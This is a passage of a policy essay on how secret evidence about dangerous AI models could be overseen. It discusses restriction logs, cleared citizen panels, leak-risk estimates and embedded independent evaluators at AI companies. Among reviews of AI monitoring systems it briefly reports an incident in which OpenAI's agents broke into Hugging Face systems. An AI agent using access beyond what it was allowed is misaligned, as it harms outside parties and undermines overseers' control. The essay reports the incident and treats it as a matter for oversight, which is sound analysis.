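This is a large improvement on a summary that omits the weakness. The citizen learns that the 90% figure is incomplete, whose judgement she is relying on, and when they must review it. But she will still underestimate the danger, because she would calculate from the published figures alone that the model adds two successes a year, while the committee estimates 3.8. The committee could add that estimate to the entry without describing the method.

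The entry may also do some harm, because the 200 novices can read it. For each extra percentage point of them who find the weakness as a result, the model would add 0.18 successes a year. If the entry raised the share from 10% to 15%, there would be 0.9 more successes a year, or about 0.2 over the three months before the repair. That harm seems tolerable in exchange for an honest decision about the release. If no repair were possible, the harm would recur every year.

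Navaie requires categories but doesn't define how specific they must be. A nervous committee could describe the material as "evaluation records", and the developer would still be following Navaie's rules while leaving the public unaware that any weakness exists.

Other secrets are dangerous even to acknowledge, which Sagar raises as an objection to Gutmann and Thompson. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a public rule could justify such replies if citizens had debated the permitted grounds and someone checked how officials used them. Every AI developer could log "details of safeguard tests" as withheld for every model, whether or not the tests had found anything. Novices would then learn nothing from an entry, but citizens wouldn't either. Navaie's procedure doesn't resolve this conflict, and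 perhaps no procedure could.

### Challenging a restriction

Under Navaie's rules, an outsider can object that a restriction is too broad, that the threat doesn't justify it, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has stayed in place past its review date. A second committee then decides, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

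These rules answer much of Mokrosinska's objection, because the committee has to justify each restriction, name the people responsible and set a date to reconsider it. When a method becomes public, citizens can judge whether they regret the secrecy. A biological method with no remedy may never become public, but someone at least has to decide again on the review date. This is a sensible middle course between a fixed deadline for publication and permanent secrecy. Navaie doesn't provide for automatic publication if the committee misses the date, so an outsider has to notice and complain.

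The procedure would also need legal force. Navaie says his proposal has not been validated, and he expects laboratories that adopt it alone to lose ground to competitors that don't. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could require it. Requirements from conferences or funders might change how researchers behave, but only a law would supply the public authority that Mokrosinska looks for, and legislators could debate that law openly, as Thompson wants.

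Outside reviewers and a public log only partly answer Sagar's objection. Reviewers named in the log have more to lose from a cover-up than anonymous officials do, and a challenger can use the log to check who they are and whether they have met their deadline. She can't check whether the threat is real, because only the committee and its successors may read the form that describes it. If she argues that the 50% is far too high, a second committee will consider the point in private and tell her whether it agrees. She could test its answer only if she, or another citizen she had reason to trust, could read the form.

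## The case for clearing ordinary citizens to see the evidence

Citizens who can't read a committee's secret form might accept its decision more readily if people like them had read the form. A cleared citizen panel, which is a minipublic whose members may see restricted evidence under a duty of secrecy, would provide such people. The guardians' argument assumes that only experts and officials can study dangerous evidence without spreading it. Supporters of a panel can reply that vetting and a duty of secrecy would work about as well on a bus driver as on a civil servant.

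A panel would also partly answer Dahl's objection to rule by experts and Sagar's objection to secret overseers. Its members would claim only to be a fair sample of the people who bear the risk. They would serve once, and nobody with an interest in the answer would have picked them, so they would have fewer reasons to abuse their position. Sagar's objection would still partly apply, because they would still be overseers with secrets.

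### How a panel would work

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) describe how groups chosen by lot could make decisions about AI. An authority gives the group a question, an outside organisation usually runs the process, and the result can range from advice to a binding decision. One subject they suggest is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. They think the case for such a process is strongest when a decision places serious burdens on people who can't easily avoid them.

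With secret evidence added, the process might have six steps:

1. **Trigger.** A law requires a panel whenever a developer relies on withheld evidence to justify releasing a dangerous model.
2. **Lot.** An independent body draws names at random and selects 50 people who match the population in age, sex, region and education.
3. **Vetting.** Officials check the 50, who promise secrecy and face penalties if they break the promise.
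4. **Briefing.** Members read the evidence in a secure room and leave their notes there. The developer presents its case, and critics with clearance attack it.
5. **Deliberation.** Members discuss the evidence in private, without the developer or any official present.
6. **Verdict.** The panel publishes its decision, the vote and its reasons, after a security officer has checked the text for dangerous detail.

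In the invented case, the verdict might read:

> We voted 34 to 16 to advise against releasing the model before 1 May 2027. The developer knows of a way round its safeguard and has not yet repaired it. The published figures imply that the model would add two successes a year. Having seen the evidence, we think the true figure is nearly four. A repair should take three months, and most of us thought any benefits could wait that long. The minority thought the extra risk over three months was too small to justify the delay.

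The minority has a point, since the weakness would add only about 0.45 successes in three months. But the dispute is about how much risk to accept, and 50 ordinary people are as entitled to settle that as anyone. A reader of the verdict learns more than she would from a log entry under Navaie's rules, though she still has to take the "nearly four" figure on trust.

### Juries that see secrets

No government or company seems to have run a panel like this, on AI or on anything else. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans what principles an AI model should follow, but they didn't need secret information to answer. The citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 didn't see any either.

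| Precedent | Who gets access | To what | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial juries | Citizens from a randomly drawn pool, without clearance | Classified documents that a judge admits as evidence | A verdict without reasons, and the evidence heard in open court |
| US federal grand juries | 16 to 23 citizens from a similar pool, sworn to secrecy | Evidence that prosecutors present or the jurors demand | The charges, if the jury approves any |
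| UK special advocates | Barristers with clearance | The government's secret evidence against a person | An open judgment, without the secret part |
| US reactor licensing | The regulator, but not the citizens' group that asked | Studies of attacks on stored nuclear fuel | The conclusion, a radiation estimate and a list of documents |
| French nuclear transparency bodies | Representatives of interested groups | Information from nuclear operators, apart from defence secrets | The bodies' published reports and opinions |

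Trial juries are the closest precedent for giving ordinary citizens access to secret evidence. The court security rules printed with the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) require clearances for court staff but not for jurors, though judges should consider warning jurors not to disclose what they see. American courts thus already trust unvetted people with classified evidence when a defendant's liberty depends on it, which weakens the claim that only vetted people can keep secrets. But jurors see only the secrets that prosecutors are willing to risk, because a judge can admit just part of a document and the government can drop a prosecution if it thinks the evidence is too dangerous to use.

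In the case against two former lobbyists for AIPAC, a pro-Israel group, prosecutors were willing to show classified evidence to jurors without clearances while hiding it from the public. The judge, T. S. Ellis, found "some authority" for showing it to the jurors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that follows government secrecy. He rejected the plan to hide it from the public. He worried less about jurors knowing secrets than about a trial that nobody outside the courtroom could check. A citizen panel that saw secret evidence would have the same problem.

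Grand juries routinely require ordinary citizens to keep secrets. A federal grand jury meets in private to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime, and a judge can punish a juror who reveals what happened. But most of what grand jurors hear is not classified. The secrecy mainly protects witnesses, investigations and suspects who are never charged, and a leak would do less damage than a leaked method for misusing AI might.

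### Special advocates and the gist

Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, barristers with security clearance who represent a person's interests when secret evidence is heard without him or his own lawyers. Once an advocate has seen the secret evidence, she normally can't discuss the case with him without permission. If the government secretly alleges that he met a terrorist in Leeds on a certain day, she can't ask him where he was. In 2011 most special advocates told the government that such hearings were inherently unfair.

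In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much a detainee himself must know about the allegations against him. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain had detained foreign nationals without charge as suspected terrorists. The court accepted that some evidence could stay secret, but held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. The procedure was unfair if the open material contained only general assertions and the decision to detain him rested wholly or decisively on secret evidence.

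British lawyers call this minimum the gist, and the court's decisions show how specific it has to be. Some detainees knew the government accused them of meeting named suspects on particular dates, and the court thought they could answer that. Two others knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism and had seen evidence about the money, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism. The court decided they had not had a fair chance to reply.

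An AI developer could make the same omission by publishing the 15% and the 90% without disclosing that the safeguard can be bypassed. Adding a sentence about "residual risks in the safeguards" wouldn't help, because nobody could dispute it. A gist of an AI finding would have to tell outsiders enough to give a relevant reply without seeing the evidence. "There is an unfixed way around the safeguard, and we expect 10% of novices to find it" would do that, because a university researcher could reply that novices had found similar weaknesses in other models far more often.

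The legal rule itself doesn't apply to AI findings. It protects people facing serious consequences from the state, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court declined to extend it to an immigration officer's discrimination claim. A citizen who might suffer from a badly judged release has a weaker legal claim to the evidence than a prisoner does, though there are many more such citizens.

The remedy also needs changing. When British ministers would not disclose the gist of secret evidence, they had to stop relying on it, so they withdrew some restrictions on suspects. That remedy would work well against a developer who cites secret evidence that a model is safe, since the developer could not justify the release without it. But if a government had secret evidence that a model was dangerous, making it drop that evidence would allow the model to be released. A better rule for AI would require a developer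 to disclose the gist before any release, but let a government suspend a model briefly without disclosing one. Officials could then have suspended Claude Fable 5 at once, but would soon have had to give Anthropic a written explanation.

American practice shows how little a person may learn when no rule requires that they be given a gist of the secret evidence. The Data Protection Review Court hears complaints, mainly from Europeans, about surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information security and classified national security information* requires the court's special advocates to hold clearances and bars them from declassifying anything. A complainant receives a standard reply that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy. Because the reply doesn't reveal which, it doesn't count as a gist.

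### Citizens who could speak but not listen

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group in California, spent years trying to see secret evidence about a storage site for spent nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The NRC had argued that security matters should not be handled in a public process. The court answered that members of the public could still contribute information, even if secrecy meant they could not receive any.

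NRC staff then studied the attacks they considered plausible and estimated that even the worst would probably expose the nearest resident to well below 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for American nuclear workers. The group thought the estimate suspiciously low and inferred that the staff had left out a severe fire in the stored fuel. It asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see the studies.

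The NRC refused, and the same court upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Writing for the court, Judge Thomas (2011) accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might well have the right clearances and that the NRC might have procedures for such a hearing. But no law required one, and the court would not second-guess the NRC's judgement that the risks outweighed the benefits. It relied on the Supreme Court's West Loch decision, although in this case the project's existence was public knowledge.

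The group did receive a list of the documents the staff had used, with the legal ground for withholding each, and a chance to dispute those grounds. Staff also told the commissioners that they knew about fires like the one in the group's scenario and that these did not change the conclusion. The group never learned why they did not, a question that a special advocate could at least have asked.

People with a security clearance can see classified information only if they also need to know it, and officials usually decide whether they do. In a lawsuit involving a former drug-enforcement agent, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that a court could make that decision instead and give cleared lawyers access over the government's objection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The parties later settled, so the ruling is a weak precedent. A law creating citizen panels would have to give them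 a right to the evidence and give someone the power to enforce that right.

France gives citizens' representatives a permanent role in nuclear safety. A 2006 law created the High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Safety (HCTISN), whose members include legislators, environmental groups, trade unions, nuclear operators and regulators. Local information commissions do similar work around individual sites. These bodies can ask operators for information, but operators can refuse to reveal defence secrets. The bodies' members represent organisations, so they are not a random sample of the public.

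The local commissions can, however, order their own studies and measurements. If a plant pollutes a river, an independent laboratory can find the pollution without reading any secret document. This resembles Kantrowitz's proposal for open research alongside secret programmes. Independent measurement works less well for an unreleased AI model, because outsiders have nothing to measure.

### Would vetting spoil the sample?

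The panel can claim to represent everyone else mainly because its members are chosen at random, and vetting skews that selection. American clearance checks consider debts, drug use, criminal records and foreign ties, which are more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and vetting rejects 40% of its members but only 10% of everyone else. The group would then make up about 14% of those who pass, and would get about seven seats on a panel of 50 instead of ten.

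Organisers could restore the three seats by drawing more names from the group. But members who pass may differ from those who fail, especially in how much they trust the authorities. People who distrust the government may also refuse to let it investigate them, and a panel without them would be a poor check on officials. A simpler remedy, as in the American rules for trial juries, is to skip the clearance and rely on a duty of secrecy.

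Minipublics are unrepresentative even without vetting. Members of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which didn't reserve seats for different groups, were more educated than the public and more likely to have white-collar jobs, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* In a study of a climate assembly in Luxembourg, Paulis (2024) notes that people who take part tend to be more engaged with politics than the average citizen.

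These differences affect how legitimate a decision seems to outsiders. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, ran a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a minipublic could make a decision seem much more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced the gain. On this evidence, losing three seats out of ten would probably do the same.

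### Why outsiders might trust a panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving authority even to ordinary minipublics. Members change their minds as they learn, so their conclusions may differ from what most people think. She argues that outsiders who accept the result without following the discussion are deferring blindly. Outsiders couldn't follow a secret panel's discussion even if they wanted to, so they could accept its result only by deferring blindly.

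Survey researchers have found that many people are nevertheless willing to defer. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* summarises a survey of about 1,000 people in Northern Ireland, conducted after a one-day minipublic on the region's constitutional future. People who saw the members as "people like them" were more likely to support the minipublic and its outcomes. This is encouraging for a cleared panel, because the public can know who its members are without knowing what they read. But the survey can't show that this perceived similarity causes the support, and support for a minipublic is not evidence that it decided well.

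Trust may also have other sources. Saude (2025) distinguishes three ways a citizens' assembly might influence the wider public: its members resemble the public, they hold experts to account, and outsiders can contribute. A secret panel could resemble the public if vetting didn't distort its membership too much. It could hold experts to account, but outsiders would have to take its word for that. Outsiders could contribute in the limited way the court required at Diablo Canyon, by submitting evidence without ever hearing the full reply.

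A secret panel would also be much less able to inform the wider public. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a randomly selected group studies a ballot proposal and writes a statement for other voters. Ársælsson and Gastil, who analysed survey experiments on 13 such reviews, explain that information from a minipublic like this can improve the wider public's knowledge of a policy. A cleared panel could pass on only the gist of the evidence it saw. Outsiders therefore mostly couldn't verify the reasons and evidence behind its decisions, which is a test Ovadya and colleagues apply to any democratic process.

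Ignoring the panel might do more harm than never convening it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) pointed out in *Scaling Up?* that earlier research had neglected the possible damage when politicians don't follow a minipublic's advice. If ministers overruled a cleared panel, they could cite further secrets, and the public would have no way to judge who was right. It would be safer to make the verdict binding, or at least to require ministers to publish a gist of their reasons for rejecting it.

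None of these studies tested a vetted panel with secret evidence. Germann's experiment could easily be adapted to test one, for example by telling some respondents that officials had screened the members and that part of the evidence would stay secret. Until someone runs such a test, it is only a reasonable guess that outsiders would trust such a panel more than they trust a company and less than they trust an open minipublic.

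### Who chooses what the panel hears?

Grand juries give reason to worry about whoever briefs the citizens. Prosecutors choose most of the evidence, and neither a judge nor the suspect's lawyer is in the room. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to approve charges in 11. A body that refuses so rarely is a weak check, though prosecutors may have brought strong cases, and many defendants plead guilty without their case going to a grand jury. Grand jurors can refuse when they are sceptical enough, as several in Washington did in 2025.

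If only the developer briefed the panel, it would have the same advantage. In the invented case, its staff could describe the weakness accurately but present the 10% estimate as settled. Few of the 50 panelists would know that other models' safeguards had failed more often. The panel needs someone with clearance and technical skill whose job is to argue against the developer, much as a special advocate argues against the government. Unlike a special advocate, this critic could discuss the evidence with the people she serves.

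The critic could also demand documents, but only those she had reason to suspect exist, like the legislators Sagar describes. A panel therefore protects the public against bad judgement more than against concealment. A criminal penalty for withholding relevant findings would help, as would outside evaluators who had tested the model themselves.

### Silence afterwards

Elected representatives have to defend their decisions, and voters can question them for years. Panel members would publish a verdict and then say nothing more about the evidence, so if a newspaper claimed that the developer had fooled them, they couldn't explain why they had believed the developer.

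In 1989 a grand jury in Colorado began investigating environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. After more than two years, jurors wanted to charge individuals. Prosecutors instead reached a deal with Rockwell, the company that had run the plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The jurors wrote their own report, but the judge would not release it in full. The foreman, a rancher named Wes McKinley, spent years seeking permission to tell the public what the jury had learned.

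Courts sometimes bar citizens from discussing restricted documents they received by accident. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a lawsuit in which the Navy mistakenly disclosed classified and controlled information to people challenging one of its projects. The trial court ordered them not to discuss the documents in court or share them, and they appealed.

The law that creates a panel could prevent a repeat of Rocky Flats. It could let members write their public reasons before they disbanded, and let the security officer remove dangerous details but not criticism. A judge could settle disagreements between the officer and the members about a passage. When the secret expired, members could return to answer questions about their decision. None of this would help with a biological method that has no remedy and may have to stay secret for the rest of the members' lives.

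### How likely is a leak?

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model that gives a rough way to estimate the risk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that conspiracies large enough to fake the moon landings would soon collapse. If *N* people keep a secret for *t* years, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any one year, the chance of exposure is

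1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The first was the NSA's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as keeping the secret for six years, which gave his lowest estimate, 4.09 in a million per person per year. The second was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, for which he counted 500 people over six years and got 245 in a million. The third was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and its estimate was close to the NSA figure.

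The table applies these estimates to a panel of 50 over ten years. The middle row is calculated as if only 300 of the NSA's staff knew about the surveillance, an invented number.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance per person per year | Chance that the panel leaks within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, counting all 30,000 staff | 4.09 in a million | 0.2% |
| NSA, if only 300 people knew | 409 in a million | 18% |
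| FBI, counting 500 staff | 245 in a million | 11% |

Grimes chose the lowest figure because it favours his opponents. If even very discreet people couldn't keep a huge conspiracy quiet, careless ones couldn't either. For a citizen panel, the same choice is incautious. The 0.2% is close to the best anyone could hope for, so it is not a good estimate of the expected risk.

Critics doubt that the model can support any precise figure. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes used only three cases, all very different and all exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, and if there are many, the estimates of *p* are too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions when far fewer people knew the secret, which makes the estimates too low. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals.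 Following the philosopher M Dentith, he adds that the people who exposed the three scandals were colleagues who discovered what was going on, rather than conspirators themselves.

In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called Grimes's values "completely unsupportable" and others attacked his equations. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the equations for groups whose size varies over time, but the formula for a constant group of 50 stands. The large uncertainty is in the value of *p*.

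The scandals are also a poor guide to AI secrets because they came out through whistleblowers who, like Ellsberg, wanted to expose wrongdoing. Data like Grimes's include only leaks that became public scandals, so they would miss a panel member who tells her brother over dinner. If she described a misuse pathway, that one careless conversation could be enough to enable harm. Leaking would end a professional evaluator's career, but a panel member would return to a job that doesn't depend on her discretion.

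The decision should depend on how much risk the panel adds. If 500 of a developer's employees already know the secret and leak at the FBI rate, the chance of exposure within ten years is about 68%. Adding 50 citizens who leak at the same rate raises it to about 72%. If only five engineers know the secret, the panel accounts for nearly all the risk.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long the information must stay secret. The developer in the invented case needs only three months to repair its safeguard, and at the FBI rate the chance that any of 50 members leaks in that time is about 0.3%. For a weakness of this kind, the risk of using a panel seems acceptable. Showing 50 people a biological method with no remedy is much harder to justify. The organisers could show them the test results but withhold the method, provided that people can judge the risk without it.

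## The case for independent evaluators who report to the public

Fewer people would learn a dangerous method if outside specialists studied it and published only their conclusions. These evaluators would tell the public how dangerous a model is and leave others to decide whether to release it and how much risk to accept. Dahl's objection to rule by experts therefore has much less force against them than against guardians, who would make those decisions themselves. But the public could not check the secret evidence, so it would need a good reason to trust the evaluators' account of it.

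### Confidential facts and published conclusions

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that openness alone can't show outsiders how far to trust an AI developer. Many of the important facts are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders can't rely on companies to check themselves either, given the poor record of self-checking in other industries. Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, and they rely on auditors who see the private records and publish an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to be audited in the same way.

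The proposed auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which outside researchers can't test. Their findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a sound conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks.

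Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much they can establish. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and go from mainly vouching for a particular system to examining more of the company. The researchers recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

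In the invented case, a level 1 auditor might confirm in good faith that the safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, without learning that the developer knows a way around it. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to find out, perhaps by interviewing engineers and reading their test records. But only a level 4 auditor could assure the public that the developer had hidden nothing important, and no auditor can honestly give that assurance yet.

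Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. Illinois's audit law forbids fees that depend on the result but lets the company choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Sagar would ask who oversees that body, though it would at least not depend on the goodwill of a single developer. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models, so they know the work well but have an interest in more of it being done.

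### From silence to quarterly reports

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems to March 2026, when one person from METR, a California non-profit, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

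They describe four amounts that evaluators might tell the public. The table applies these to the invented case.

| What the evaluators publish | What a citizen might read | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since she would not know that anyone had examined the model |
| A statement that the review took place | "We examined the model's safeguards from 1 to 21 January 2027." | Very little, and she might wrongly take it as a sign that the safeguards work |
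| A summary | "The safeguard has a weakness that the developer has not repaired. We estimate that the model would add nearly four successes a year." | Judge the release, if she trusts the evaluators |
| A detailed report | The summary, with the number of attacks the evaluators tried, their reasons for expecting 10% of novices to find the weakness, and a list of what they could not see | Ask another expert whether 10% is reasonable |

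Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay in the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would then announce which recommendations it will follow and explain why it rejects any important ones. A summary takes less work and reveals less to an attacker, but the evaluators and the company may disagree about what belongs in it. The company might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed a serious weakness.

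Companies are more willing to host evaluators if they can redact the report. Charnock and colleagues would therefore allow narrow redaction rights, provided that the evaluators keep editorial control, the company can't cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and the evaluators say whether any cut affects their conclusions. METR (2026) had already gone further in March. It read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its own view of the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's reasons.

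An exit clause gives the company more power by letting it block the findings altogether. Suppose ten companies host assessments, four of the assessments find serious problems, and three of those four companies block publication. The public then sees seven reports, one of which describes serious problems, and may conclude that about 14% of companies have such problems when the true figure is 40%.

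In the version that Charnock and colleagues describe, the company must still disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that three assessments had ended without a report, and they could reasonably suspect bad news, since a company has little reason to hide good news. The clause is much more harmful if the company can also hide that the assessment took place, because the missing report then becomes a deep secret.

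### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR ran a pilot project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, explains the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public hearing about it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

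The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that the text does not mention the companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR openly said that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and considers the terms better than earlier ones, under which it needed a company's approval to publish certain reports. But a citizen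 would still have learned little about which of the four companies was the most careless.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators at Anthropic could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October, although one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

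According to these sources, the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source said that the companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks. A training method, for example, might explain why a model misbehaves and also be worth copying.

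Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. A right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it applies only to new evaluators, and a company that can cut anything confidential may be able to remove most of the evidence without changing the conclusions.

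In a public letter in September, evaluators asked, at a minimum, for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how the evaluation should work.

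Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published clearer terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in general, the design of the models. According to the terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined" categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

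These terms are close to what Amodei had promised, but they don't cover every evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is in the highest, and evaluators in the middle tier will have similar rights to publish but see less. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working on those terms as it reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic may later give it more freedom, but for now an evaluator working on one of the most dangerous subjects has less freedom to publish than METR.

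OpenAI's terms let the public see less. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested the company's monitoring of its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The exercise ended before OpenAI endorsed editorial independence, and the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

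### Evaluators as guests

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

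METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. After comments from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually had.

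Rules about money can't remove this pressure, which would remain even if evaluators owned no shares, took no fees and never hoped for a job at the company. METR and Redwood worried that the public would lose future investigations, which is a public-spirited reason to be tactful. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would do more, because a company that disliked one report could not respond by refusing the next investigation.

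Secrets might also leak through evaluators. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. As with a citizen panel, the risk that six more people add depends on how many people already know the secret.

### The redactions of November 2026

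On 5 November METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked with the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to prepare for each new model.

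METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

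Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a real information hazard, but a company would also want to hide such evidence from its competitors, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same cuts for safety alone.

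McCandlish said this study was separate from the new embedded arrangement. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the October terms limit redaction to narrow categories. The narrower limits might not have made much difference, because according to Charnock and colleagues, the categories Amodei proposed in September included commercially sensitive information, which could cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

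### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He agreed with Hardwig that people have to rely on experts, but denied that their trust must be blind. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

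A disagreement between METR and Anthropic provides a test of the list. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the company's report and much other non-public data. A layperson who wants to know whether Anthropic missed its own warning sign must therefore choose between two experts whose evidence she can't see.

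Secrecy damages the first test most. Goldman accepted that laypeople often can't follow experts' arguments, but thought they could still notice which side answered the other's objections and which ignored them. Readers can't easily do this when both sides are discussing redacted evidence. They also can't ask a university scientist to explain the evidence, because she hasn't seen it either.

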